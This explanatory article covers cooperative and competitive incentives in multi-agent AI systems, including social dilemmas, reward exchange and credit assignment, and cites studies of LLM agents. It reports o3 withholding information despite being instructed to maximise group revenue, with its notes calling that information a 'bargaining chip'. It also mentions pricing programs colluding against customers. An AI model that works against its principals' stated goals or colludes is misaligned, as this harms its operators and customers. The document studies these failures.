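# Cooperative and competitive incentives in multi-agent AI systems, and mechanism design for shared goods

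## Rewards, games and shared goods: the basic ideas

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment, so what each one achieves depends partly on what the others do. An agent here is a program that observes, acts and receives a reward. It may be a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards whatever behaviour has earned reward, or a large language model (LLM) that works from written instructions. Examples of multi-agent systems include warehouse robots in one aisle, pricing programs in one market and coding assistants in one repository. When Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets and recommended actions to commanders in battle.

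The designer of a multi-agent system can reward each agent for its own results, for the results of the whole group, or for beating the other agents. This choice strongly influences whether the agents help one another. The tools for analyzing it come mostly from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices, and from the economics of goods that many people share.

### How rewards make a game

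In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The environment fixes the players and actions, and the reward scheme fixes the payoffs, so two designers can put identical agents into identical environments and create different games by rewarding them differently. When the interaction runs over many steps, researchers usually model it as a Markov game, in which the agents' joint actions also move the environment from one state to the next. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses Markov games as the general framework for both cooperative and competitive settings.

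A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness in it. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do, and strictly dominant if it always does better. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of LLM agents in social dilemmas, use these payoffs, with agent A's listed first:

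| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a game between agents A and B, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore strictly dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so they end up with 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated.

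Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In many games no agent has a dominant strategy, because the best action depends on what the others do. Equilibrium is then the usual guide to where self-interested agents might settle. But it describes rational play, and a trained policy may never reach it. An LLM may never have earned a real reward for anything in the game, because the payoffs exist only as numbers in its instructions.

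Social welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, is the common measure of how well the group does. Here it is 4 when both agents cooperate, 3 when one does, and 2 when neither does. The price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium, here 4/2 = 2. Some authors invert the fraction and would write 1/2. The definition uses the worst equilibrium because a designer often cannot control which equilibrium the agents reach.

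A sum of rewards does not show how they are divided among the agents. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of pursuers to catch an evader and found that they needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated coordination. The shared reward did not make their behaviour fair, however, and the learned strategies tended to skew captures towards one team member. A designer who cares about how rewards are divided has to include that in the measure.

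### Common interest, conflict, and the middle

Games fall into three kinds according to how the agents' payoffs are related. In a common-interest game, whatever is better for one agent is better for all. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is a type of mixed-motive game called a social dilemma, in which each agent may gain by defecting, yet all prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

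One change to the reward scheme can move the same situation from one kind to another. Suppose the environment produces the payoffs in the matrix above, and the designer chooses what to pay the agents on that basis:

| Each agent earns | Both cooperate | Only B defects | Only A defects | Both defect | Kind of game | Dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | Mixed-motive | Defect |
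| The sum of both payoffs | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | Common-interest | Cooperate |
| Its own payoff minus the other's | 0, 0 | −3, 3 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | Zero-sum | Defect |

The middle row shows a team reward, where every agent receives the same reward based on the group's result. The bottom row rewards agents only for being ahead, so they gain no more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, although the environment still produces twice as much when both cooperate. Rewards can also fall anywhere between these extremes. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in mixed-motive settings, treats the relative weight of cooperation and competition as an adjustable parameter and notes that equilibrium behaviour changes qualitatively as this weight varies. One way to locate the change is the self-interest level, which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social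 Dilemmas* (2025) defines as the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice.

*VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that handle both images and text, classes a game as mixed-motive when the reward functions are neither identical nor zero-sum. Read literally, this definition misclassifies some games. It would count a game as mixed-motive if two agents always divide exactly 10 points, though they are in pure conflict, or if one agent earns twice as much as its teammate from every shared success, though their interests don't conflict. An easier mistake to make in practice is to confuse symmetric goals with common interest. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents who both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals, which makes them rivals. Common interest requires that agents rank the outcomes identically, as teammates do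 when they win or lose together. Giving every agent the instruction "maximise your score" makes their goals symmetric but does not by itself give them a common interest.

Pure conflict is rarer than the history of AI research might suggest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws on a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that are possible when two players have two actions each and only the ranking of their payoffs matters. It notes that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually creates more common interest, since any two can gain by working together against the third. Yet many of the field's best-known results come from games of pure conflict: chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. There is a good technical reason to study such games, because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum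 game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A designer can therefore perfect one agent without knowing which opponents it will face.

Common-interest games offer no such guarantee. Two agents might earn 2 each if both save their data in format X, 1 each if both use format Y, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria. A third equilibrium, in which each agent independently picks X with probability 1/3, is worse than either and makes the price of anarchy 3. Agents that settle on format Y get half the welfare they could have had, just as two defectors do in the prisoner's dilemma. But because a good equilibrium exists and neither agent has any reason to lie about its plans, a single message may be enough to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection remains dominant even after the agents exchange messages, so somebody has to change the payoffs or the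 rules.

### Incentive and behaviour

"Cooperative" can describe a game's incentives, meaning how its rewards link the agents, or it can describe the agents' behaviour. Much confusion in this area comes from inferring one from the other.

Agents with a common goal can fail to work together simply because their habits conflict. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules that had them pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Newer models also have trouble with teamwork. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each had to add one feature to a shared piece of software. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent adding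 both features alone.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) reports a more puzzling failure. The researchers put ten copies of one model into an environment where each task needed pieces of information that other agents held. There was no penalty for sending a piece, the sender kept its copy, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of what perfect play would achieve, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. To find the cause, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When every request was answered automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. When they automated the requests and left only the sending to o3, it reached 15%, because it was withholding information.

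This is strong evidence about o3 and somewhat weaker evidence about the other models. o3-mini answered about 95% of requests when its copies wrote them. This fell to 17% only when the system generated the requests, so the volume of automatic requests may explain part of the drop. The instructions gave the agents a group goal, but each agent's payoff came only from the tasks it submitted, so a selfish agent would neither gain nor lose by helping. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction–utility gap, and found that a small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that had been withholding. For at least some models, an instruction to care about the team apparently does not have the same effect as a team reward.

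Agents with conflicting interests also sometimes cooperate against their incentives. GPT-4o, the oldest model that Tewolde and colleagues tested, cooperated about half the time in most of their one-shot dilemmas, while newer models nearly always defected. Agents may also cooperate because the surrounding rules reward it. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from everyone defecting and 1 is the payoff from everyone cooperating, the six models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts with payments attached. Each model had the same instruction throughout, which was to maximise its own points.

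Designers sometimes want agents to compete rather than cooperate. For example, sellers' pricing programs can learn to cooperate with each other to keep prices high, at customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues therefore classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether the designer wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion is when agents cooperate where they should compete.

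### Public goods and common-pool resources

Many social dilemmas involve something that a group shares. A public good is one that nobody can stop others from using and that use does not deplete. A shared codebase is close to a public good. If one coding agent repairs a flaky test or documents an obscure function, every other agent working there benefits, and reading the documentation doesn't use it up. But only the agent that did the work spent time and tokens on it. Free riding means benefiting from a shared good without helping to provide or maintain it. An agent that is rewarded only for closing its own tickets has an incentive to free ride by leaving the flaky test for another agent to fix.

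Agents are also hard to exclude from a common-pool resource, but each agent's use leaves less for the others. A computing cluster without quotas is an example, since every job an agent launches lengthens the queue for the rest. Agents take too much from such a resource because each keeps the gain from its own use while the loss is spread among all of them, whereas they contribute too little to a public good because everyone benefits but only the contributor gives something up.

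Whether something is a public good or a common-pool resource depends on how access to it is controlled and which part of it is considered. Access permissions can shut agents out of a codebase, and a scheduler with quotas turns shared compute into private allotments. A repository that is a public good to its readers may also contain a common-pool resource, such as the queue of changes waiting for automated tests.

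Economists study free riding with the public goods game. Each of *N* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* of it into a common pot. The pot grows by a multiplier α, and all players receive equal shares of it whatever they put in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write player *i*'s payoff as

payoff*ᵢ* = (*e* − *cᵢ*) + α × (sum of all contributions) / *N*

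Take four agents with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 64 and each agent gets 16. If none contribute, each keeps its 10. A lone free rider keeps 10 and collects a quarter of 48, which makes 22, while the three contributors get 12 each. A lone contributor gets back a quarter of 16, or 4, and the others have 14. The full set of cases for one agent, assuming all-or-nothing contributions, is this:

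| Other agents who contribute | Payoff if it contributes | Payoff if it keeps its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, an agent earns 6 more by keeping its tokens than by contributing them. Each token contributed adds 1.6 to the group's total but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is the one in which every agent free rides. Total welfare in that equilibrium is 40, compared with a possible 64, so the price of anarchy is 1.6.

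The dilemma arises only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players, *N*. At 1 or below, the group gains nothing from contributions. Above *N*, contributors get back more than they put in, so even selfish agents contribute. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, adding agents lowers the private return on each token, from 0.4 with four agents to 0.16 with ten, so the temptation to keep tokens grows with the group.

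Experiments with LLM agents often use close variants of this game; *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) has the same four players and multiplier, with 20 tokens each. Agents' behaviour in such games depends on more than the payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a version with seven agents, who could choose to join a group whose members could punish and reward one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The prompts in that study gave the agents no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise their own points. This difference may explain some of the gap between the high contributions from some models in 2025 and the near-universal defection in the newer study by Tewolde and colleagues.

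### Choosing the rules

Game theory usually takes the rules as given and works out what the players will do. Mechanism design instead starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which agents pursuing their own ends will produce it. Broadly, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. The designer takes what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective, which considers the welfare of a whole population rather than how an individual can do well within it.

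A fine is one of the simplest mechanisms. Suppose any agent in the four-agent game that keeps its 10 tokens must pay 7. A lone free rider's payoff then drops from 22 to 15, less than the 16 it would earn by contributing. An agent facing three free riders earns 4 by contributing and only 3 by keeping its tokens. Contributing is now the dominant strategy, so all four agents contribute and none pays the fine. A bonus of 7 for contributing would change their choices in the same way, but the designer would pay out 28 tokens a round for contributions that add only 24 to the group's total.

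The fine works because the designer can see who contributed and already knows that the good is worth having. Contributions may be fairly easy to observe when they are tokens in a pot, and much harder when they are careful documentation. But if each agent values a shared test suite differently and only the agent itself knows its value, the designer has to ask, and an agent that is charged more for reporting a higher value will understate it. Economists have devised payments that make honest reporting each participant's best choice, though these payments have drawbacks too.

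## Testing whether the rewards create a social dilemma

Fines, bonuses and shared rewards correct one particular problem, in which each agent gains from actions that cause the group a larger loss. Low social welfare does not prove that the agents have this problem, because they may never have learned the skills they need, or each may be waiting for another to act. A fine would not help in either case. One way to test for the problem is to check three conditions on the payoffs, plot the payoffs for different mixes of agents, measure the strength of the conflict, and then test whether agents that fail to cooperate are able to do so.

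### The three conditions

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* defines a social dilemma by three conditions, which must hold for every agent:

1. Social welfare is higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects, whatever the others do.
2. For at least one combination of the others' choices, the agent itself earns more by defecting.
3. The agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

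The four-agent public goods game passes all three tests. Each contributor raises total welfare by 6 but lowers its own payoff by 6, and agents get 16 each if all contribute but 10 each if none do. An agent earns more by defecting whatever the others choose, which Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call a strict dilemma. In a partial dilemma, defecting earns more only in some cases. In a stag hunt, for example, two cooperators might earn 4 each and two defectors 1 each, while an agent that defects on a cooperator earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. An agent earns more by cooperating with a cooperator, so it has reason to defect only if it expects the other to defect.

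Game theorists distinguish between defecting out of fear that the other player will defect and defecting out of greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) sets out the classic two-player definition of a social dilemma, which requires at least one of these motives. The prisoner's dilemma has both. The distinction matters because reassuring players that others will cooperate can remove fear but not greed.

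The definitions give different results for games in which some cooperation is wasted. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a group averts a disaster if enough members contribute. Suppose four agents each start with 1, a contribution costs 1, and everyone gets 2 if at least two contribute. Welfare is 4 with no contributors, 3 with one, 10 with two, 9 with three and 8 with four. Every contributor except the second lowers welfare, so the game fails condition 1, although it passes the older many-player test based on fear and greed. The difference matters in practice because these agents need a way to settle which two of them contribute, and a rule that treats all four alike cannot do that.

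### Plotting the payoffs

The conditions for a social dilemma are easy to check when the payoffs fit in a table, but in a Markov game an agent takes hundreds of small actions, and no single action amounts to cooperating. Researchers therefore choose two whole policies, label one "cooperate" and the other "defect", and treat the choice between them as the agent's only decision. They then run the environment with every possible mix of the two policies across agents and average the rewards for each mix.

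A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the results. The horizontal axis shows how many other agents cooperate. One line shows what an additional agent earns by cooperating, and another shows what it earns by defecting. Many authors add a third line for social welfare. In the public goods game, the cooperation line runs through 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the defection line is 6 higher at every point. A defection line that is higher at the left end indicates fear, and one that is higher at the right end indicates greed. If the lines cross and the cooperation line is higher on the left, the group can settle into a mix of cooperators and defectors.

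*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents such diagrams for five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna in two grid worlds. The prompt told each copy to care either about the whole group (cooperators) or only about its own score (defectors). In OpenHarvest, where picked apples regrow only near other apples, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, so a lone cleaner among defectors earned more than it would have if nobody had cleaned. The rewards in OpenCleanup therefore created greed but not fear. The lines are rough because each mix of cooperators and defectors was run only three times, but they fit the models' behaviour in a separate experiment. When five different models shared a world, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river in OpenCleanup while two others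 almost stopped, but in OpenHarvest it stopped leaving apples to regrow.

The diagram can fail to reveal a social dilemma if the "cooperators" act much like the "defectors", because the lines then lie close together. This can easily happen when the labels are only words in a prompt. Willis and colleagues (2026) prompted three models for strategies using attitudes such as "altruistic" or "selfish", then compared how the strategies responded to every possible history of a short game. In all three games they studied, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies differed least between the two attitudes.

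Unequal agents need to be plotted separately, because a strong agent may gain from defecting where a weak one does not. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore plots cooperation and defection for each type of agent. A designer who has only records of past runs can use a cruder test from *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). It checks whether individuals who cooperate more earn less while groups that cooperate more earn more, as expected in a simple dilemma. These correlations can mislead if, for example, the most skilled agents are also the most cooperative.

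### How much self-interest the agents can keep

Two games can both be dilemmas and differ greatly in how hard they are to fix. The self-interest level measures the difficulty by means of reward exchange, in which every agent keeps a share *s* of what it earns and divides the rest equally among the other *n* − 1 agents. If *rᵢ* is what agent *i* earns in the environment, it ends up with

*rᵢ*′ = *s* × *rᵢ* + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

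At *s* = 1, agents exchange no rewards. At *s* = 1/*n*, every agent receives an equal share of the total, which is a team reward. In between, each agent receives a fixed share of the others' rewards. The self-interest level, *s*\*, is the highest *s* at which cooperation is the dominant strategy.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating costs agent A 1 and brings B 2. After the exchange A bears only *s* of that loss and receives 1 − *s* of B's gain. Cooperating therefore pays if 2(1 − *s*) is greater than *s*, which means that *s* must be less than 2/3. If both agents keep 0.6, the game becomes:

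| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **A defects** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns more by cooperating in either column. The environment pays out exactly what it did before, and only the division has changed.

The same reasoning works for the four-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. An agent that contributes a token loses 0.6, and each of the three others gains 0.4. After the exchange, the contributor bears 0.6*s* of the loss and receives (1 − *s*)/3 of the others' combined gain of 1.2, or 0.4(1 − *s*). It therefore gains from contributing if *s* is less than 0.4. In general, the limit is the multiplier divided by the number of agents, so with the same multiplier, each of ten agents would have to keep less than 0.16 of its own reward. Large groups have to share nearly everything, though slightly less than under a team reward,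 where each of the ten would keep 0.1.

Agents can also cooperate partially. Suppose each agent's first five tokens are multiplied by 2.4 and the next five by 1.6. The limit is then 0.6 for the first five and 0.4 for the rest, so agents that keep half their rewards will contribute exactly five tokens. If a designer sees partial cooperation, *s* may simply be too high.

The self-interest level compares gains with losses within one game, so multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number does not change it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested language models on a prisoner's dilemma with rescaled payoffs, in one version a tenth of their original size. A rational agent would play every version the same way, but, as the title indicates, the scale affected what the models did. For LLM agents, the level therefore describes the incentives but is a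 less certain guide to behaviour.

Equal exchange makes agents give up more of their rewards than necessary when each affects only some of the others. Willis and colleagues, in their 2023 preprint, give the example of three agents in a ring, where each can gain 1 by defecting or give 3 to the next agent by cooperating. With equal exchange, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards, because half of what an agent hands over goes to one whose choice does not affect it. If each gives a share only to the agent that benefits it, the limit rises to 3/4. In a ring of ten, the limit is 1/4 with equal exchange and still 3/4 with targeted transfers. A chain of software agents in which each prepares the input for the next has a similar structure. Targeting does not raise the limit when the benefits of cooperating spread evenly over the group, as in the public goods game.

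Standard optimisation software can find the best pattern of transfers, given a complete table of payoffs. Each added agent doubles the length of that table and, on a laptop, roughly tripled the solving time, which reached 86 seconds for 17 agents. The calculation also does not account for fairness. In one example, an agent that earned three times as much as its partner ended up with the same reward. If the agents have to agree to the transfers, some may refuse. In the game of chicken, a partial dilemma in which defecting is better only against a cooperator, an agent that expects the other to cooperate would rather exploit it than agree to transfers. A designer who sets the rewards directly can avoid this problem by imposing the transfers.

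### Estimating the level by training

A Markov game has no payoff table, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the self-interest level by training agents with different values of *s* and finding the values at which they start to cooperate. It uses three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent grid worlds, and trains a separate policy for each agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

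Two of the environments have seven agents each, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain in the patch, and an empty patch never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only while pollution in a river stays below 40%, and an agent cleaning the river is not eating.

The researchers first trained one agent that kept its whole reward, then added the others one at a time so that the policies could learn how the environment worked before other agents made it harder. Next they lowered *s*, the share of its own reward that each agent kept, in steps and continued training from the selfish policies. They deliberately chose this hard starting point because if selfish agents began to cooperate at some value of *s*, cooperation was probably the only stable outcome of training at that value. The estimate was the largest *s*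 at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any *s*.

The group's average total reward around the turning point was as follows:

| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The researchers put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent weights its own reward two and a half times as heavily as any one other agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as heavily in Clean Up. A team reward would weight all agents' rewards equally, giving a self-interest level of 0.14.

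The gap between the two environments may not be real. The researchers counted a total as worse if the p-value was below 0.1, and in Clean Up the total at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, both environments would get the same estimate.

In one recording of Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and got its reward from its share of what the others picked. Commons Harvest shows that a dilemma can also depend on group size. All five training runs went well with two to four agents, even when each kept its whole reward, but total reward collapsed with five to seven. In a larger group, an agent that strips a patch bears a smaller share of the damage.

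In a follow-up without the gradual curriculum, agents with a team reward learned to cooperate, but agents at the estimated self-interest level earned the most in both environments. Payoffs alone cannot explain the difference, since both schemes make cooperation the better choice. The researchers suggest that a team reward makes learning harder. Seven agents contribute to the total, so each agent's actions barely change it. An agent therefore gets a weak signal about which of its actions helped, and it may learn to leave the work to others. A larger stake in its own results strengthens the signal. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

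Agents in the follow-up also learned to cooperate with a share slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. So the estimate is cautious, as it is the level at which agents give up selfish habits, and agents without them may need less help.

These figures come from five training runs with one algorithm, and the researchers say that longer training or more runs might change them. "Full cooperation" means only the best result that training found. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less than one agent alone, so they would have done better if six of them had stood idle. The method requires retraining the agents at every value of *s*, which is much more practical for small policies than for large language models.

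### An apparent dilemma

The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, looks like a standard social dilemma. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which pay the eater 1, or green ones, which pay 2 split equally among all five. Blue mushrooms pay 3 split among everyone except the eater, and orange ones destroy red ones. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one seems to give up 0.6 to benefit the others.

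Yet reward exchange did not help, and total reward fell slightly as agents shared more. The Schelling diagram shows why. Welfare was highest with one defector, which breaks condition 1, and agents generally earned more by cooperating. Eating green mushrooms was the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. When other agents later find and eat the new green ones, the first agent also collects 0.4 from each.

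PPO agents that trained in a group of five from the start did not discover this, because the benefit arrived many steps after the action. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and ended up with low total rewards. Agents that started alone, when eating a green mushroom gave them the full reward of 2, learned the better habit and kept it as the group grew. A designer who looked only at the reward rules and the first group's low totals would have wrongly blamed selfishness instead of the training, and started sharing rewards.

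This conclusion is incomplete because the diagram compares only the policies that training happened to produce. Blue mushrooms create the most reward but give the eater nothing directly, so there might be a conflict over them that no trained policy was good enough to reveal.

### Unwilling or unable

In Externality Mushrooms, agents failed without any conflict of interest. Yadav and colleagues deliberately removed the conflict from their information-sharing experiment by ensuring that the sender loses nothing by sharing a piece of information. Ten agents play 20 rounds with two open tasks each. Every task needs four pieces of information, and a public directory lists who holds which piece.

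Condition 2 fails here because no agent ever earns more by withholding. Reward exchange leads to the same conclusion. The sender loses nothing and the receiver gains, so even the smallest stake in the others' rewards would make sending the better choice. Payoffs therefore cannot explain why o3 did so badly at sharing, though they do explain defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which newer models nearly always choose.

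Automating one half of the exchange at a time helps to locate the fault. A low score when software makes the requests points to withholding, and a low score when software sends the replies points to poor requests or unsubmitted work. The researchers also tried three remedies, each on otherwise unmodified agents. All results are percentages of the 204 tasks that a simple cooperative program completed:

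| Model | Unmodified | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Rankings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
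| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly on their own, for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% once software made its requests, so it shared when asked but was poor at asking. o3 improved when software handled its replies instead. GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both requests and replies.

The private notes that the agents wrote each round support the diagnosis of o3. The researchers' text search found language about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first in 39% of o3's notes. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. The search found no such language in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. It found such language in only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes, which makes deliberate withholding a less likely cause of that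 model's low score under automatic requests. The notes are weak evidence either way, since a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its actions.

The explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit tasks at once. The sharing bonus paid the sender $1,000 per piece, a tenth of the value of a task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit the claim about bonuses, since the bonus nearly tripled its output while the protocol raised it by 83%. The results for GPT-5-mini fit less well, because the automation test indicated that its problem was withholding, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol orders agents to answer requests, so it addresses willingness as well as competence, and a model's improvement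 under it doesn't show which one was lacking. Neither remedy was complete, and even with the bonus, o3 finished only about half of what was possible.

Hiding the rankings had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini doubled its output from a very low base, and o3-mini and GPT-5-mini improved by 29% and 49%. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse, though its results varied so much between runs that this may be chance. The researchers suggest that seeing the others' revenue made some models competitive. But the change also removed system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, so it is unclear which removal mattered.

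All eight models date from 2025 and each had only five runs, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The method applies to any system in which software can take over one side of an exchange. Designers would do best to use it at the group size they intend to deploy. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group to 20 agents, the ceiling rose from 204 tasks to 400, but DeepSeek-R1 completed 82, slightly fewer than its ten-agent groups did.

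## Rewarding a team and giving each agent its due credit

Sometimes one designer owns all the agents and wants a single result from them, such as a correct answer or a fully searched building. The designer then has no need to divide anything between rival owners and can simply pay every agent the group's result. If *G*(*a*) is the result when the agents take the joint action *a*, each agent *i* receives

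*Rᵢ* = *G*(*a*)

This team reward removes every conflict of interest, but an agent cannot tell from it which of its own actions helped. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), lists this credit assignment problem among the field's four main challenges.

### Slow learning and lazy agents

Suppose each of *n* agents adds its own amount to the group result, and these amounts vary independently from trial to trial with the same variance σ². An agent that tries something new has to detect the effect against noise from the others with variance (*n* − 1)σ². In a group of 101, the standard deviation of that noise is ten times that of the agent's own contribution. The number of trials needed to average it out grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group. The other agents are also learning, so the best response to them keeps changing. A weak signal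 of this kind may have held back the team-rewarded agents in Clean Up.

When the signal is this weak, some agents become lazy, contributing almost nothing to a team that is still being rewarded. This differs from free riding in the public goods game, where the free rider keeps the tokens it doesn't contribute. Under a pure team reward, effort doesn't reduce an agent's reward, so a lazy agent gains nothing by being idle and remains so because training has failed to correct it.

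Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two LLM agents take turns solving maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and a reasoning agent carries out the steps, and training applies the reward for the final answer equally to every turn. The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of that agent's steps and checking how much the prediction of the next step changed. Over training, the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero, and the agent often produced blanks or copied its partner. The pair scored 74.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training, down from 75.0% before.

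The researchers traced part of this to the training objective, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both end in a correct answer, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Lazy conversations tend to be short, so training reinforces them. Zhang and colleagues add that short failures are penalised less, but their own formula penalises them more, so the bias should favour laziness only when the answer is right. The bias comes from the learning rule, so a designer who studied only the payoffs would not find it.

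### Paying for the difference an agent makes

A difference reward pays each agent the group result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

*Dᵢ*(*a*) = *G*(*a*) − *G*(*a*₋ᵢ)

Here *a*₋ᵢ is the same joint action with agent *i* removed. Suppose agents A, B and C can each cover one of three sites, and the group result is the number of sites covered. A and B are both at site 1 and C is at site 2, so *G* = 2. Removing A leaves both sites covered, so A's difference reward is 0, and so is B's. Removing C uncovers site 2, so C's is 1. The table compares this with a team reward and with a scheme that splits the value of each site equally among the agents there:

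| Reward | A, at site 1 | B, at site 1 | C, at site 2 | A, if it alone moves to site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three schemes give A a reason to move to site 3, though the gain is only 0.5 under the equal split. The team reward works less well when several agents experiment at once. If A tries site 3 in the same trial in which C moves to site 1, the group still covers two sites, so A's team reward stays at 2, as if its move had achieved nothing. A's difference reward rises from 0 to 1, because without A only site 1 would be covered.

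The equal split can fail when sites differ in value. Suppose sites 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3, 2 and 1. A now receives 1.5 at site 1 and would receive only 1 at site 3, so it stays, and the group gets 5 instead of a possible 6. Under a difference reward, A receives 0 at site 1 and would receive 1 at site 3, so it moves. The team reward also gives A a reason to move, since it rises from 5 to 6.

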